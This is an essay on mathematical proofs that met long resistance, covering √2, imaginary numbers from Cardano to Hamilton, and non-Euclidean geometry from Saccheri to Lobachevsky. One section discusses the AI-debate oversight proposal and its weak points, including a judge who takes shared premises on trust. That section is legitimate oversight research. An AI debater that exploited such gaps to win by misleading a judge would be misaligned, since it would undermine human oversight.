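# Mathematical results resisted despite checkable proofs, and what they imply for AI debate

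## What a proof asks its reader to accept

A mathematical proof argues from stated assumptions to a conclusion by steps that a competent reader can check. Mathematicians and philosophers have long treated proof as the most secure form of knowledge. The philosopher Carl Hempel wrote in 1945 that a theorem, once proved, "is established once and for all". The historian of mathematics Michael Crowe quotes and disputes this view in *Ten Misconceptions about Mathematics and Its History* (1988).

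Competent people who could follow the arguments opposed imaginary numbers, non-Euclidean geometry and Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets, in each case for decades or longer. This is puzzling if Hempel was right, because anyone able to follow a proof should then end up believing its conclusion. The puzzle now matters in practice for AI safety research, where one proposal, called debate, relies on a judge who can be persuaded by small, checkable steps.

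Stubbornness could explain some of the opposition. The philosopher Robert Fogelin allowed that an argument may fail because one party is "dense or pig-headed", but he distinguished these failures from clashes of underlying principle, in which both sides may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous and still disagree. Aberdein (2022), in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*, argues that such clashes occur in mathematics too. To tell which kind of dispute a given case was, we need to know what a proof requires of its reader besides attention.

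### A short proof, line by line

Every proof starts from premises, which are statements, definitions or rules that its author uses without proving them. The author then uses rules of inference to derive new lines from earlier ones. For instance, one such rule derives "B" from "if A, then B" and "A". An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. A valid argument can therefore have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. For example, "All even numbers are prime; 8 is even; so 8 is prime" is valid, but its first premise and its conclusion are false.

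A valid proof therefore obliges a reader to accept its conclusion only if they accept its premises and rules. A reader who finds the conclusion unbelievable can keep the rules and reject a premise without making a logical error.

The classical proof that no fraction has a square equal to 2 is short enough to show every point where the reader accepts something.

| Line | The proof | What the reader grants |
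|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose that p and q are positive whole numbers and (p/q)² = 2. | One may reason from an assumption in order to refute it. |
| 2 | Choose p and q so that they have no common factor above 1. | Every fraction has a form in lowest terms. |
| 3 | Then p² = 2q², so p² is even. | The rules of algebra; "even" means "twice a whole number". |
| 4 | So p is even. | Every whole number is even or odd, and odd numbers have odd squares. |
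| 5 | Write p = 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², and q is even as well. | The same algebra and the same fact about squares. |
| 6 | So p and q share the factor 2, which contradicts line 2. | A statement and its denial cannot both be true. |
| 7 | So no such p and q exist. | An assumption that leads to a contradiction is false. |

A reader who is unsure of line 4 can ask for a justification. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, so its square is 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is also odd. Line 2 can be proved too, because cancelling a common factor makes both numbers smaller, and positive whole numbers cannot keep shrinking forever. But the reader's questions must eventually reach statements that the author does not justify further.

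### What a critic can refuse

A reader can refuse a step, saying for example that line 4 does not follow from line 3. This objection is the easiest to settle, because both parties accept the rules for checking the line. It is also quite often justified. Crowe's examples include André-Marie Ampère, who in 1806 published a proof that every continuous function is differentiable (roughly, that an unbroken curve has a definite slope at each point). Karl Weierstrass later gave an example of a continuous function with no slope anywhere. In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a book of nearly 500 errors by more than 300 mathematicians. The mathematician René Thom thought such errors harmless, since colleagues catch any significant one almost immediately. Euclid's *Elements* is evidence against this, because readers took more than two thousand years to notice that many of its proofs rely on postulates Euclid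 never stated. The conclusions survived, but the episode shows that expert readers can miss a gap in a proof when they already believe the conclusion.

A critic who finds every step of a proof in order may still refuse a premise. The early Greek geometers around Pythagoras had reason to want to do this with the √2 theorem, which in their terms means that the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. *Redefining Revolutions* (Aberdein 2018) quotes the historian Kurt von Fritz, who wrote that this discovery "destroyed with one stroke the belief that everything could be expressed in integers". It also repeats the legend that Hippasus of Metapontum, the reputed discoverer, drowned in a shipwreck. Even ancient writers read that story as an allegory, so it is poor evidence for how anyone received the proof. The logical position is clearer. A short argument contradicted the Pythagoreans'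 general belief about number, and they could not keep both. The belief was given up, and mathematicians then needed a new concept of ratio.

A reader can reasonably reject a premise because of its consequences. Crowe argues that mathematicians have accepted many systems of axioms because of the results they yield, much as physicists accept a hypothesis because its predictions are correct. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whom he cites, held that we are often less certain of the axioms than of the theorems we derive from them. A repugnant theorem can therefore count against an axiom, just as a good one can support it. Definitions can be judged by their consequences too. Euclid ended the *Elements* with the theorem that there are only five regular solids. Gluing two regular tetrahedra face to face makes another solid with equal equilateral faces, and Crowe has little doubt that Euclid, if shown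 this solid, would have kept the theorem and tightened his definition of "regular".

The theorem's usual wording, "√2 is irrational", also requires the reader to accept that √2 is a number. The proof's seven lines are all about whole numbers, and they show that no fraction squares to 2. A reader could accept the entire proof and conclude that no number squares to 2. Checking the lines again would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether √2 exists.

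What mathematicians can offer this reader is a model: an interpretation of a theory's terms in another theory under which all its axioms come out true. For √2 one can build it out of fractions. Take ordered pairs (a, b) of fractions, add them part by part, and multiply them by the rule

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac + 2bd, ad + bc).

Let the pair (a, 0) stand for the fraction a. Then (0, 1) × (0, 1) = (2, 0), so the pair (0, 1) can serve as √2. Dividing by (a, b) requires a² − 2b² to be nonzero, and the seven-line proof guarantees that it is unless a and b are both zero.

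A theory is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms. Using the pairs, any contradiction in the arithmetic of fractions extended by √2 could be translated into a contradiction about fractions alone. A result showing that one theory is consistent if another is consistent is called a relative consistency result. A critic who already accepts the arithmetic of fractions therefore takes on no additional risk of contradiction by accepting the extension, though the original risk remains. The result also does not force anyone to accept that the new objects exist, and a stubborn critic may reply that a pair of fractions is not a number.

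The last thing a reader can object to is the method of proof. Almost nobody objects to concluding, as in line 7, that an assumption is false because it leads to a contradiction. Objections begin with a related rule, that every statement is either true or false whether or not anyone can find out which. A well-known sequel to the √2 theorem uses this rule to show that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 raised to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2 squared, which is 2, and that is an example. One of the two must therefore work, but the proof does not establish which. Mathematicians call such an existence proof non-constructive, because it gives no way to find or build the thing in question.

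Intuitionists, followers of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, accept the seven lines but reject the sequel. They have not overlooked anything in it. Aberdein lists their dispute with classical mathematicians among the deep disagreements in mathematics. Criteria he takes from the philosopher Michael Lynch explain why it lasts, since the two sides share no further principle that would settle it and each can defend its own principle only by arguing in a circle. He also notes that a dispute may be deep indirectly, when people argue over an ordinary claim and their positions commit them to different principles, whether they realise it or not. A critic's complaint therefore does not reliably show what the critic refuses to accept. Asking what would satisfy the critic is more informative, because a corrected line, a model and an explicit construction answer different complaints.

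Finally, a person may accept a theorem and deny that it matters. The fraction 99/70 has the square 9801/4900, which exceeds 2 by only 1/4900, so the irrationality of √2 makes no difference to a carpenter who uses that fraction. Logic alone cannot show the carpenter that the theorem matters. As Hempel himself pointed out in a later book, from any true statement p one can validly deduce "p or q" for every q, so deduction alone yields endless truths that interest nobody. If Crowe is right, nearly everyone abandoned the nineteenth-century work on conic sections although nobody had attacked it, and indifference has ended more mathematics than refutation has.

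### Crowe's "laws"

Crowe had earlier, in 1975, published ten "laws" (the quotation marks are his) on patterns of change in the history of mathematics. One was that new concepts often meet forceful resistance even when they are logically acceptable. The last, and most discussed, was that revolutions never occur in mathematics. He meant that mathematicians do not overthrow and irrevocably discard an established theory the way chemists discarded phlogiston. V. A. Shaposhnikov reports, in a Russian-language work on the controversy that followed, that similar work by the mathematician Raymond Wilder had inspired the list.

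Crowe presented his ten laws in six pages of the journal *Historia Mathematica*, which left room for examples and a historian's judgement but hardly for a count of how many new concepts met resistance and how many did not. He supported the law on revolutions with the opinions of Joseph Fourier, Hermann Hankel and Clifford Truesdell, but later lost much of his confidence in it. Reading Imre Lakatos's history of a theorem about polyhedra, in which one published proof after another turned out to be flawed, led him to doubt that mathematics only accumulates. By 1992 he thought that whether mathematics has revolutions depended largely on how the word is defined.

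The law on resistance deserves similar caution, because it records a pattern that a well-read historian noticed, without measuring how often it occurs. The phrase "logically acceptable" is also a problem. A concept that is acceptable by present standards may have had no model, and so no demonstration of relative consistency, when its critics met it. Mathematicians calculated with complex numbers long before they first justified them as pairs of real numbers in the 1830s.

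Crowe suggested in 1988 that some mathematicians opposed complex and transfinite numbers because they lacked a sense of history: they took the foundations of mathematics as fixed and did not see that good results can be a reason to change them. On this account, they would have been rejecting the proofs' premises. But this diagnosis is easier to make in hindsight. Brouwer also proposed changing the foundations, which meant giving up results that earlier mathematicians had regarded as certain, and most of his colleagues declined. Mehrtens (1976), in *T. S. Kuhn's Theories and Mathematics*, instead explained Crowe's laws through the sociology of the scientific community and influences from outside mathematics. The two accounts are compatible, and only the details of a particular dispute can show how much each explains.

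### Debate between AI systems

Debate is a training or oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. The two systems state their answers and take turns making short statements, then a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues support this claim with theorems about idealised judges, but they call the claim itself empirical. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater names the lemma that contains the first mistake, the other defends it, and they narrow the dispute until a single inference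 remains. The judge can then see whether the last statement follows from the three before it without understanding the technical terms. This procedure suits a judge who doubts a step, but in the example the judge takes the three earlier statements, which both debaters accept, on trust. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that an honest debater's case may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. They also acknowledge that a debater may have to convince the judge that an unfamiliar kind of reasoning is sound, which they say "might prove to be impossible".

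## Imaginary numbers: right answers from symbols without a meaning

In his *Ars Magna* of 1545, the Italian physician and mathematician Girolamo Cardano asked how to divide 10 into two parts whose product is 40. No ordinary numbers will do, because the product of two parts of 10 is never more than 5 × 5 = 25. Cardano applied the usual rule for quadratic equations anyway and obtained 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15. These add up to 10, and if one treats √−15 as something whose square is −15, their product is 25 + 15 = 40. But positive and negative numbers both have positive squares, so √−15 is neither positive nor negative. Mathematicians came to call such roots "impossible" or "imaginary". Cardano thought the exercise as useless as it was subtle. A sceptic could agree, and read √−15 as a sign that the problem has no solution in ordinary numbers.

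### A cubic with an ordinary answer

Cubic equations made this reading much harder to keep. The *Ars Magna* also contains a formula for equations of the form x³ = px + q. To derive it, write x as a sum u + v. Since (u + v)³ = 3uv(u + v) + u³ + v³, the sum solves the equation whenever 3uv = p and u³ + v³ = q. One therefore needs two numbers, u³ and v³, whose sum is q and whose product is p³/27. This is the same kind of problem as dividing 10 into two parts, and the same rule gives

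x = ∛(q/2 + √(q²/4 − p³/27)) + ∛(q/2 − √(q²/4 − p³/27)).

Rafael Bombelli, an engineer, applied the formula to x³ = 15x + 4 in his *Algebra* of 1572. Here one has to divide 4 into two parts whose product is 125, which is just as impossible as Cardano's problem, and the result is

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

Yet the equation has the solution x = 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. Bombelli found that he could get from the formula to this answer if he calculated with √−1 as though it were a number whose square is −1:

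(2 + √−1)³ = 8 + 12√−1 − 6 − √−1 = 2 + 11√−1 = 2 + √−121.

Similarly, 2 − √−1 is a cube root of 2 − √−121. The two cube roots add to 4 because their imaginary parts cancel.

Any reader in 1572 could check the final answer by substituting it into the equation, using only whole numbers. But to reach it, Bombelli had assumed that √−1 obeys the ordinary rules for multiplying out brackets and for cancelling, which nobody could derive from anything more basic. The calculation could also go wrong in the choice of cube roots, because each of the two expressions has three, and taking one root from each gives a solution only if their product is 5, as the condition 3uv = 15 requires. Substitution shows that the calculation succeeded in this case, but not that the same method will work on other equations.

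Cardano's formula produces square roots of negative numbers whenever a cubic has three different real solutions (that is, ordinary positive or negative numbers). Bombelli's equation is one such cubic, with solutions 4, −2 + √3 and −2 − √3. There, one can avoid imaginary numbers by guessing the solution 4 and dividing it out. No such guess is available for x³ = 3x + 1, which has three real solutions, none of them a fraction. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1843 that any formula for the solutions of such a cubic that uses only arithmetic and roots must involve imaginary numbers.

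The proof needs one fact from the theory of equations. Suppose that someone builds up real numbers from fractions, adding one new root at a time, and at some stage first reaches a solution r. Then the root added at that stage must be a cube root, ∛a, and it equals A + Br + Cr² for some A, B and C that were already available. The equation (A + Br + Cr²)³ = a must also hold with either of the other two solutions in place of r. All three solutions are real, and a has only one real cube root, so all three satisfy A + Bx + Cx² = ∛a. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so B and C must be zero. But then ∛a = A, which was already available, so adding it could not have made r reachable.

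Mathematicians who refused imaginary numbers therefore had to give up any general formula of this kind, but they could still find the answers. For example, the solutions of x³ = 3x + 1 are twice the cosines of 20°, 140° and 260°, which anyone with trigonometric tables could look up.

### Quantities less than nothing

The most determined opponents of imaginary numbers were British, and they objected to negative numbers first. Francis Maseres, a lawyer and mathematician, published his *Dissertation on the Use of the Negative Sign in Algebra* in 1758. His main point, in a passage quoted by the Swedish university KTH, is that a plus or minus sign attached to a single quantity means nothing unless it affects some other quantity. On this view, "a − b" is an instruction to take b from a, while "−b" on its own is incomplete because there is nothing to take b from. The book still teaches algebra.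 According to its full title, which the University of St Andrews lists in its biography of Maseres, it demonstrates the usual rules for the sign and explains quadratic and cubic equations without negative roots.

William Frend went further in *The Principles of Algebra* (1796). He wrote in the preface that a number "submits to be taken away from a number greater than itself", but that trying to take it from a smaller one is ridiculous. He called talk of numbers less than nothing and of imaginary numbers "jargon, at which common sense recoils". *From Imaginary quantity to Complexe number* (Flament, 2018) reproduces the preface at length. Frend was a competent mathematician who had come second in the Cambridge mathematics examinations of 1780. *Early Criticism of the Symbolical Approach to Algebra* (Pycior, 1982) connects his mathematics with his religion. Frend became a Unitarian, decided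 that religious authorities had duped him into believing in the Trinity, and resolved to accept nothing else on authority, including Newton's use of negative numbers. This may explain why he examined the foundations of algebra so closely, but it has no bearing on whether he was right about them.

Frend argued that algebra is arithmetic with letters in place of numbers, and that a number is a count or an amount. To subtract is to take away, and one cannot take away more than there is, so "3 − 5" and its square root stand for nothing. The conclusion follows from the premises, and Frend accepted its consequences, including the loss of the theorem that every equation has as many roots as its degree. He called that theorem a "fallacious notion" that Newton had no right to.

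The best evidence that the critics had a point is that Woodhouse, who defended both negative and imaginary numbers, agreed with them about the usual proof that minus times minus makes plus. That proof starts from the product (a − b)(c − d), with a greater than b and c greater than d. In *On the Necessary Truth of Certain Conclusions* (1801), Woodhouse accepted that it establishes nothing about the product of −a and −b standing alone. He defended the rule because it always gives correct results. If −x = a − b and −z = m − n, one can rewrite these as x = b − a and z = n − m, multiply the positive quantities, and get the same result that the rule of signs gives directly. Following Frend would mean checking at every line which of two quantities was larger, and Woodhouse thought this would destroy the chief advantage of algebra.

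### Why the answers came out right

If operations with imaginary numbers are unintelligible, the Scottish mathematician John Playfair asked in *On the Arithmetic of Impossible Quantities* (1778), "why are they not also useless?" He agreed with the critics that an imaginary expression is only a mark of impossibility, and that a process "into which no idea is introduced" does not deserve to be called reasoning. But he also agreed with those who used imaginary numbers that the results were true, since geometers had confirmed many of them by rigorous proof.

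His explanation compares the circle with the hyperbola. Writing i for √−1, as mathematicians now do, the sine and cosine of an angle a are

sin a = (e^(ia) − e^(−ia)) / 2i and cos a = (e^(ia) + e^(−ia)) / 2.

Multiplying out the exponential formulas for sine and cosine, which contain i, gives sin a × cos b = ½ sin(a + b) + ½ sin(a − b). The height and horizontal distance of a point on the hyperbola x² − y² = 1 have almost the same formulas, (e^a − e^(−a))/2 and (e^a + e^(−a))/2, but without i. Multiplying these out gives the same theorem for the hyperbola, and every line has a meaning. Playfair concluded that the imaginary calculation is really this one, so that strictly it proves a result about the hyperbola, which we then carry over to the circle by analogy. He also worked out where the analogy has to be adjusted. For instance, a product of two heights changes sign between the two curves.

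Playfair himself drew a testable prediction from this account, that imaginary numbers should help only in problems about angles or logarithms. Even Bombelli's cubic fits the prediction, because solving a cubic with three real solutions amounts to dividing an angle into three equal parts. But the explanation made the method weaker than proof, and Woodhouse objected to that. He argued that the only way to find out where the analogy holds is to investigate both curves directly, so the imaginary calculation is worthless until somebody has confirmed its result by other means.

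Woodhouse proposed to treat the rules openly as assumptions. We can prove that e^x equals the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … when x is real, but we cannot prove the same for e^(ix), so he let e^(ix) abbreviate the series with ix in place of x. He called the equation "not proved, but assumed". He was confident that this was safe because he thought a method that keeps giving true conclusions must rest on some principle. A writer in the *Edinburgh Review*, quoted in the periodicals index SciPer, denied that the principle had to be one of sound logic, and called imaginary arithmetic "one glaring instance of the contrary". The reviewer had the stronger argument, because a run of true results is good evidence for a method but does not show how far the method extends. By 1801 mathematicians had already found cases where extending a familiar rule failed.

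### Rules that did not extend

For positive numbers, √a × √b = √(ab). If the rule held for negative numbers too, one could argue that

−1 = √−1 × √−1 = √((−1) × (−1)) = √1 = 1.

The second equality is wrong because it applies a rule for positive numbers to negative ones. Good mathematicians disagreed about which rule to use instead. In his *Algebra*, Leonhard Euler multiplied √−3 by itself to get −3, but he gave √−2 × √−3 as √6, where the modern convention gives −√6. One can defend Euler by letting √ stand for both square roots at once, but then a calculation no longer has a single answer. The English textbook writer William Emerson held that the product of two different imaginary quantities must be imaginary, because impossible factors could not yield a real result. Authors had still not settled the matter at the end of the eighteenth century, so a critic who was told to carry on with the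 usual rules could fairly ask which rules were meant and what justified them.

Logarithms caused a longer dispute. Johann Bernoulli argued that since (−x)² = x², twice the logarithm of −x equals twice the logarithm of x, and so log(−1) = log 1 = 0. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied that −1 has no real logarithm. Euler showed around 1750 that every number has infinitely many logarithms. Those of −1 include πi, 3πi and −πi, and none of them is zero. Bernoulli's argument fails because it treats the logarithm as a single value. Jean d'Alembert was not persuaded, and Lazare Carnot was still discussing the dispute in his *Géométrie de position* of 1803, as *The Imaginary of algebra* notes. Bernoulli had also found that the circumference of a circle of radius r is 4r × log(√−1)/√−1, which is correct if one takes πi/2 as the logarithm of √−1. Playfair nevertheless called it "wholly insignificant"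 as a way of measuring the circle, and useful only as a rule for eliminating the expression when it appeared elsewhere.

### Lines in a plane

By then several people had given √−1 a geometric meaning. Caspar Wessel, a surveyor, presented the idea to the Danish academy in 1797, and Jean-Robert Argand published it independently in Paris in 1806. Carl Friedrich Gauss endorsed it in 1831. In this interpretation, a + bi is an arrow that runs a units to the right and b units up. Adding two arrows means placing one at the end of the other, and multiplying them means multiplying their lengths and adding their angles. Multiplying by −1 is then a half-turn and multiplying by i is a quarter-turn, so i² = −1 because two quarter-turns make a half-turn.

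Bombelli's calculation can be drawn with arrows in the plane. The arrow 2 + i has length √5, so its cube has length √125, which is also the length of 2 + 11i. Taking the cube root of 2 + 11i requires dividing its angle by three, which explains the trisection in Playfair's account.

British readers first met the idea in 1806 in a paper by Adrien-Quentin Buée, a French priest living in London. Buée argued that √−1 is the mean proportional between 1 and −1 (1 is to √−1 as √−1 is to −1) and must therefore be a line at right angles to both. Phillips recounts in *George Peacock and the Development of British Algebra 1800-1840* that Playfair reviewed the paper in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1808. Playfair objected that a line of the same length at 120° to one and 60° to the other would also be a mean proportional, so the argument did not prove that the line had to be perpendicular.

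The objection exposed a real gap in the proof. John Warren, a Cambridge fellow, explained in *Consideration of the Objections Raised against the Geometrical Representation* (1829) that Buée had never defined what it means for lines to be in proportion when direction counts. Warren supplied the missing definition, under which four lines are in proportion if their lengths are and if the angle from the third to the fourth equals the angle from the first to the second. A mean proportional between 1 and −1 must then halve the angle between them, so it is perpendicular to both, and the 120° line no longer qualifies.

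Some critics told Warren that √−1 could not stand for a line because it was a sign of impossibility. He answered that fractions and negative numbers can be signs of impossibility too. If the answer to a question about a number of people is 2½, the question has no solution, but nobody concludes that there are no fractions. He answered the complaint that geometry does not belong in algebra by saying that his definitions were hypotheses, true in the same sense as the hypothesis that a line drawn backwards is negative. This is a strong reply to anyone who uses negative numbers, but it would not have convinced Frend, who rejected that hypothesis too.

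### Peacock's symbols and Hamilton's pairs

In his *Treatise on Algebra* (1830), George Peacock of Cambridge separated "arithmetical" algebra, in which one may subtract only a smaller number from a larger one, from "symbolical" algebra, which keeps the same rules but drops the restrictions. Its symbols need not stand for anything while one calculates, and one interprets them afterwards where possible. Peacock acknowledged that arithmetic suggests the rules of symbolical algebra but does not prove them.

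For two decades, the views of Augustus De Morgan, professor of mathematics in London and a friend of Frend's, lay somewhere between those of these two men. Pycior traces them through letters and reviews. In 1828 he told Frend that beginners should learn only strict arithmetic with letters, but that a "science of symbols" should come later in the course. Peacock's book at first seemed to him like "symbols bewitched, and running about the world in search of a meaning". By 1835 he had accepted the symbolical approach as a science. In the 1840s he reclassified it as an art and reserved the word "science" for the part of algebra that gives symbols a meaning and interprets the results. He used negative and imaginary numbers throughout, but changed his opinion of what kind of knowledge they provided.

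Frend or his daughter Sophia, De Morgan's future wife, or perhaps both, wrote a short comic play satirizing this kind of algebra. In it, twenty Cambridge students reason that De Morgan teaches a thousand times faster than other professors and so deserves a thousandth of the fee. De Morgan, who had taught that a negative answer means one should reverse a sign in the question, reverses the calculation and charges a thousand times the fee. Pycior says the satire is unfair because Peacock's rules do not permit just anything. But she finds that British mathematicians of the 1830s had no clear account of what limits such rules must respect, including whether they must be consistent, so whoever wrote the play had some excuse.

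Osborne Reynolds, a new Cambridge graduate, made the complaint seriously in an anonymous 1837 pamphlet. Peacock had given the rules multiplication obeys without saying what multiplication is, and Reynolds inferred that it was just the writing of a cross between two letters and not an operation at all. A modern algebraist would answer that the rules are enough. This is safe only if the rules are consistent, and Peacock had no proof that they are.

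William Rowan Hamilton's work contains what such a proof requires. The Irish mathematician disliked Peacock's approach too, and later recalled that it had first struck him as an affair of "black strokes upon white paper". In *Theory of Conjugate Functions, or Algebraic Couples* (1837) he replaced a + bi by the pair of real numbers (a, b). Pairs add part by part, and they multiply by the rule

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc).

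This is the previous section's rule for √2 pairs, with −1 in place of 2. The pair (a, 0) behaves like the real number a, and (0, 1) × (0, 1) = (−1, 0), so (0, 1), a pair of real numbers, is a square root of −1. Dividing by (a, b) requires a² + b² to be nonzero, which holds unless a and b are both zero.

One can now redo Bombelli's calculation using only ordinary arithmetic with real numbers. Since (2, 1) × (2, 1) = (3, 4), the cube of (2, 1) is (3, 4) × (2, 1) = (6 − 4, 3 + 8) = (2, 11). Similarly, the cube of (2, −1) is (2, −11), and (2, 1) + (2, −1) = (4, 0). The pairs also show why √a × √b = √(ab) can fail. Both (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the square (−1, 0), and if we choose one square root for every number, nothing in the rule for multiplying pairs guarantees that the chosen roots of a and b will multiply to the chosen root of ab.

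Like the √2 pairs, these are a model, and they show that the arithmetic of complex numbers (numbers of the form a + bi) is as safe from contradiction as that of the real numbers. Anyone who accepts the real numbers can therefore trust the rules for √−1 in every calculation, not just those whose answers someone has checked. Later models reduced non-Euclidean geometry to Euclidean geometry, showing that it is equally safe from contradiction.

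Frend rejected the real numbers because half of them are negative. Hamilton's answer was to base algebra on time. A step from one moment to another can go forwards or backwards, and a negative number is the ratio of two steps in opposite directions. Few people adopted this approach. Later in the century, mathematicians again used pairs, this time to find an answer closer to Frend's own terms. Let (a, b), with a and b whole numbers from zero upwards, stand for "a take away b", and treat (a, b) and (c, d) as equal when a + d = b + c. Define the product of (a, b) and (c, d) as (ac + bd, ad + bc). Then (0, 1) represents −1, and (0, 1) × (0, 1) = (1, 0), so minus times minus makes plus. This construction never requires taking a larger number from a smaller one, though Frend could still have denied that (0, 1) is a number.

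### Use, justification and the remaining critics

Mathematicians calculated with √−1 for 265 years, from Bombelli's *Algebra* to the publication of Hamilton's pairs, before they had this kind of guarantee. During that time, Euler and d'Alembert used imaginary exponentials to solve differential equations. Pierre-Simon Laplace used them to find the values of definite integrals, though Flament quotes him as regarding such passages from the real to the imaginary as a means of discovery, comparable to induction, whose results still needed proof. Laplace, one of the most successful users of the method, thus agreed with its critics about what it proved. By the time the British were arguing over Peacock, Augustin Cauchy and others on the Continent had made functions of complex numbers into a new branch of analysis. Craig Fraser, reviewing a survey by Adrian Rice for Mathematical Reviews (2003), describes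 British work on complex numbers between 1750 and 1850 as largely independent of the Continental work and at a lower level.

It is hard to say how many people still objected. Historians used to present Hamilton as the only critic of symbolical algebra in the 1830s. Pycior argues that scepticism was widespread, citing Frend's letters, the play, Reynolds's pamphlet, and reservations from De Morgan, William Whewell and Philip Kelland. Phillips concludes nearly the opposite because few criticisms reached print. The evidence covers only a handful of people, several of whom knew each other, so it shows that Hamilton was not the only critic more clearly than it shows how common scepticism was.

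Whewell, Kelland and Gauss had doubts about how to justify or teach a kind of algebra that they did not propose to abandon. Whewell worried about students who manipulated symbols without understanding them. Kelland, a professor in Edinburgh, wanted to extend the definitions of arithmetic step by step, because he thought this carried no risk of making inconsistent assumptions. According to Flament, even Gauss went on wondering about the metaphysical nature of √−1 after 1831.

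Frend did propose to abandon it, at least as a science. In 1836 he wrote to De Morgan that he respected his "art" and expected valuable discoveries from it, just as craftsmen ignorant of mechanics had built useful machines. But he wanted certainty, and he predicted that the "figment" √−1 would last among mathematicians "not much longer than the Trinity does among theologians". When he died in 1841, he was the last major British opponent of negative numbers.

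## Non-Euclidean geometry: sound deductions from a refused premise

Frend complained that algebraists reasoned with symbols that meant nothing. Non-Euclidean geometry uses words that everyone understands, such as "point" and "straight line", but starts from an assumption about points and lines that almost everyone before the nineteenth century considered false.

That assumption is the denial of Euclid's fifth postulate, or parallel postulate. Suppose a straight line crosses two others in the same plane, and the interior angles on one side add up to less than two right angles. According to the postulate, the two lines will meet on that side if extended far enough. Rowe's *Euclidean Geometry and Physical Space* also gives a simpler version, named after John Playfair: through a point not on a given line there is at most one parallel to it, that is, at most one line in the same plane that never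 meets it. Euclid could prove without the postulate that there is at least one, so denying the postulate means accepting that two or more parallels to a line can pass through the same point.

Readers complained about the parallel postulate from antiquity onwards, though hardly any of them doubted it. The Greek philosopher Proclus wanted to strike it from the list of postulates because he thought it was a theorem, as Heath reports in his commentary on the *Elements*. Many people tried to supply the missing proof, but they usually assumed something equivalent to the postulate. John Wallis did so knowingly in a proof he published in 1693, which assumed that any triangle can be copied at any size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry* says he was apparently the first to see that this assumption and the parallel postulate can replace each other.

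### Saccheri's quadrilateral

In 1733 the Italian Jesuit Giovanni Girolamo Saccheri tried to prove the parallel postulate by assuming it was false and looking for a contradiction, the method used in the proof about √2. He drew a base AB, raised equal perpendiculars AC and BD at its ends, and joined C to D. By symmetry, the angles at C and D are equal. The postulate makes them right angles, so the figure is a rectangle. Without it, they might both be obtuse or both be acute. According to the University of St Andrews, al-Khayyami and Nasir al-Din al-Tusi had already studied these three cases.

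Saccheri refuted the obtuse case in his thirteenth and fourteenth propositions, and *Proposition XXIII of Saccheri's Euclides* accepts his refutation as correct. It relies on Euclid's assumption that one can extend a straight line without limit. (Mathematicians later gave up that assumption too, and obtained another geometry.)

The acute case gave no such contradiction. Saccheri deduced from it that the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180°, and that some pairs of lines approach each other forever without meeting. These results are now theorems of hyperbolic geometry, which keeps Euclid's other assumptions and denies the parallel postulate. But Saccheri concluded that the hypothesis was "absolutely false; because it is repugnant to the nature of straight lines", in the translation quoted by MacTutor, which also mentions some disagreement about whether he meant it.

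Saccheri argued that two lines approaching each other forever would join at an infinitely distant point and have a common perpendicular there, which is impossible for two different straight lines. This treats an infinitely distant point as an ordinary one, and the facts he needed hold only for ordinary points. He also could not settle the matter from the definition of a straight line, since Euclid's says only that it is a line "which lies evenly with the points on itself". *Repugnant to the nature of a straight line*, an episode of the podcast Opinionated History of Mathematics, argues that Saccheri used emotional language to cover the gap, but "repugnant" was also an ordinary scholastic term for logical incompatibility.

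Saccheri's deductions from the acute case were mostly sound, but he used a faulty step to reject that case. He had expected the premise to be false from the start.

### The geometry of Lobachevsky and Bolyai

In 1829, Nikolai Lobachevsky, a professor at Kazan in Russia, published a geometry based on denying the parallel postulate. János Bolyai, a Hungarian army officer, published his own in 1832 as an appendix to his father's textbook, as Swetz recounts. Neither knew of the other's work. Both deduced consequences from denying the postulate, as Saccheri had, but they accepted the results.

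Lobachevsky, in *Geometrical Researches on the Theory of Parallels* (1840), starts with a point A at a distance x from a line. Some of the lines through A cut the given line and others do not. On each side of the perpendicular from A there is a boundary between the two kinds, and Lobachevsky reserves the word "parallel" for the two boundary lines. The angle between a boundary line and the perpendicular is called the angle of parallelism, Π(x). In Euclid's geometry it is always 90°. In Lobachevsky's it is

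Π(x) = 2 arctan(e^(−x/k)),

where k is a fixed length. (He chose his unit of length so that k = 1.) If x is 0.693k, for example, e^(−x/k) is ½ and the angle is about 53.1°. A line through A can therefore lean towards the given line by almost 37° and still never reach it. But if x is only a thousandth of k, the angle is about 89.94°, and it would be hard to tell the difference from Euclid's geometry by measurement.

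The area of a triangle is also surprising. If its angles are A, B and C, measured in radians (so that 180° is π), then

area = k² × (π − A − B − C).

Cutting a triangle in two with a line from one corner to the opposite side shows why the shortfall in its angles behaves like an area. The cut divides the angle at that corner between the two pieces and creates two new angles that add up to π, so the shortfalls of the pieces add up to the shortfall of the whole, just as their areas do. It follows that no triangle can have an area greater than πk², however long its sides are, and that two triangles with the same angles have the same area. Nobody can therefore make a scale copy of a triangle, which Wallis had assumed to be possible.

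Bolyai announced on the title page of *The Science Absolute of Space* that the truth or falsity of Euclid's postulate "can never be decided a priori", meaning by reasoning alone. He was right, but neither he nor Lobachevsky had proved it.

### Silence, neglect and a hostile report

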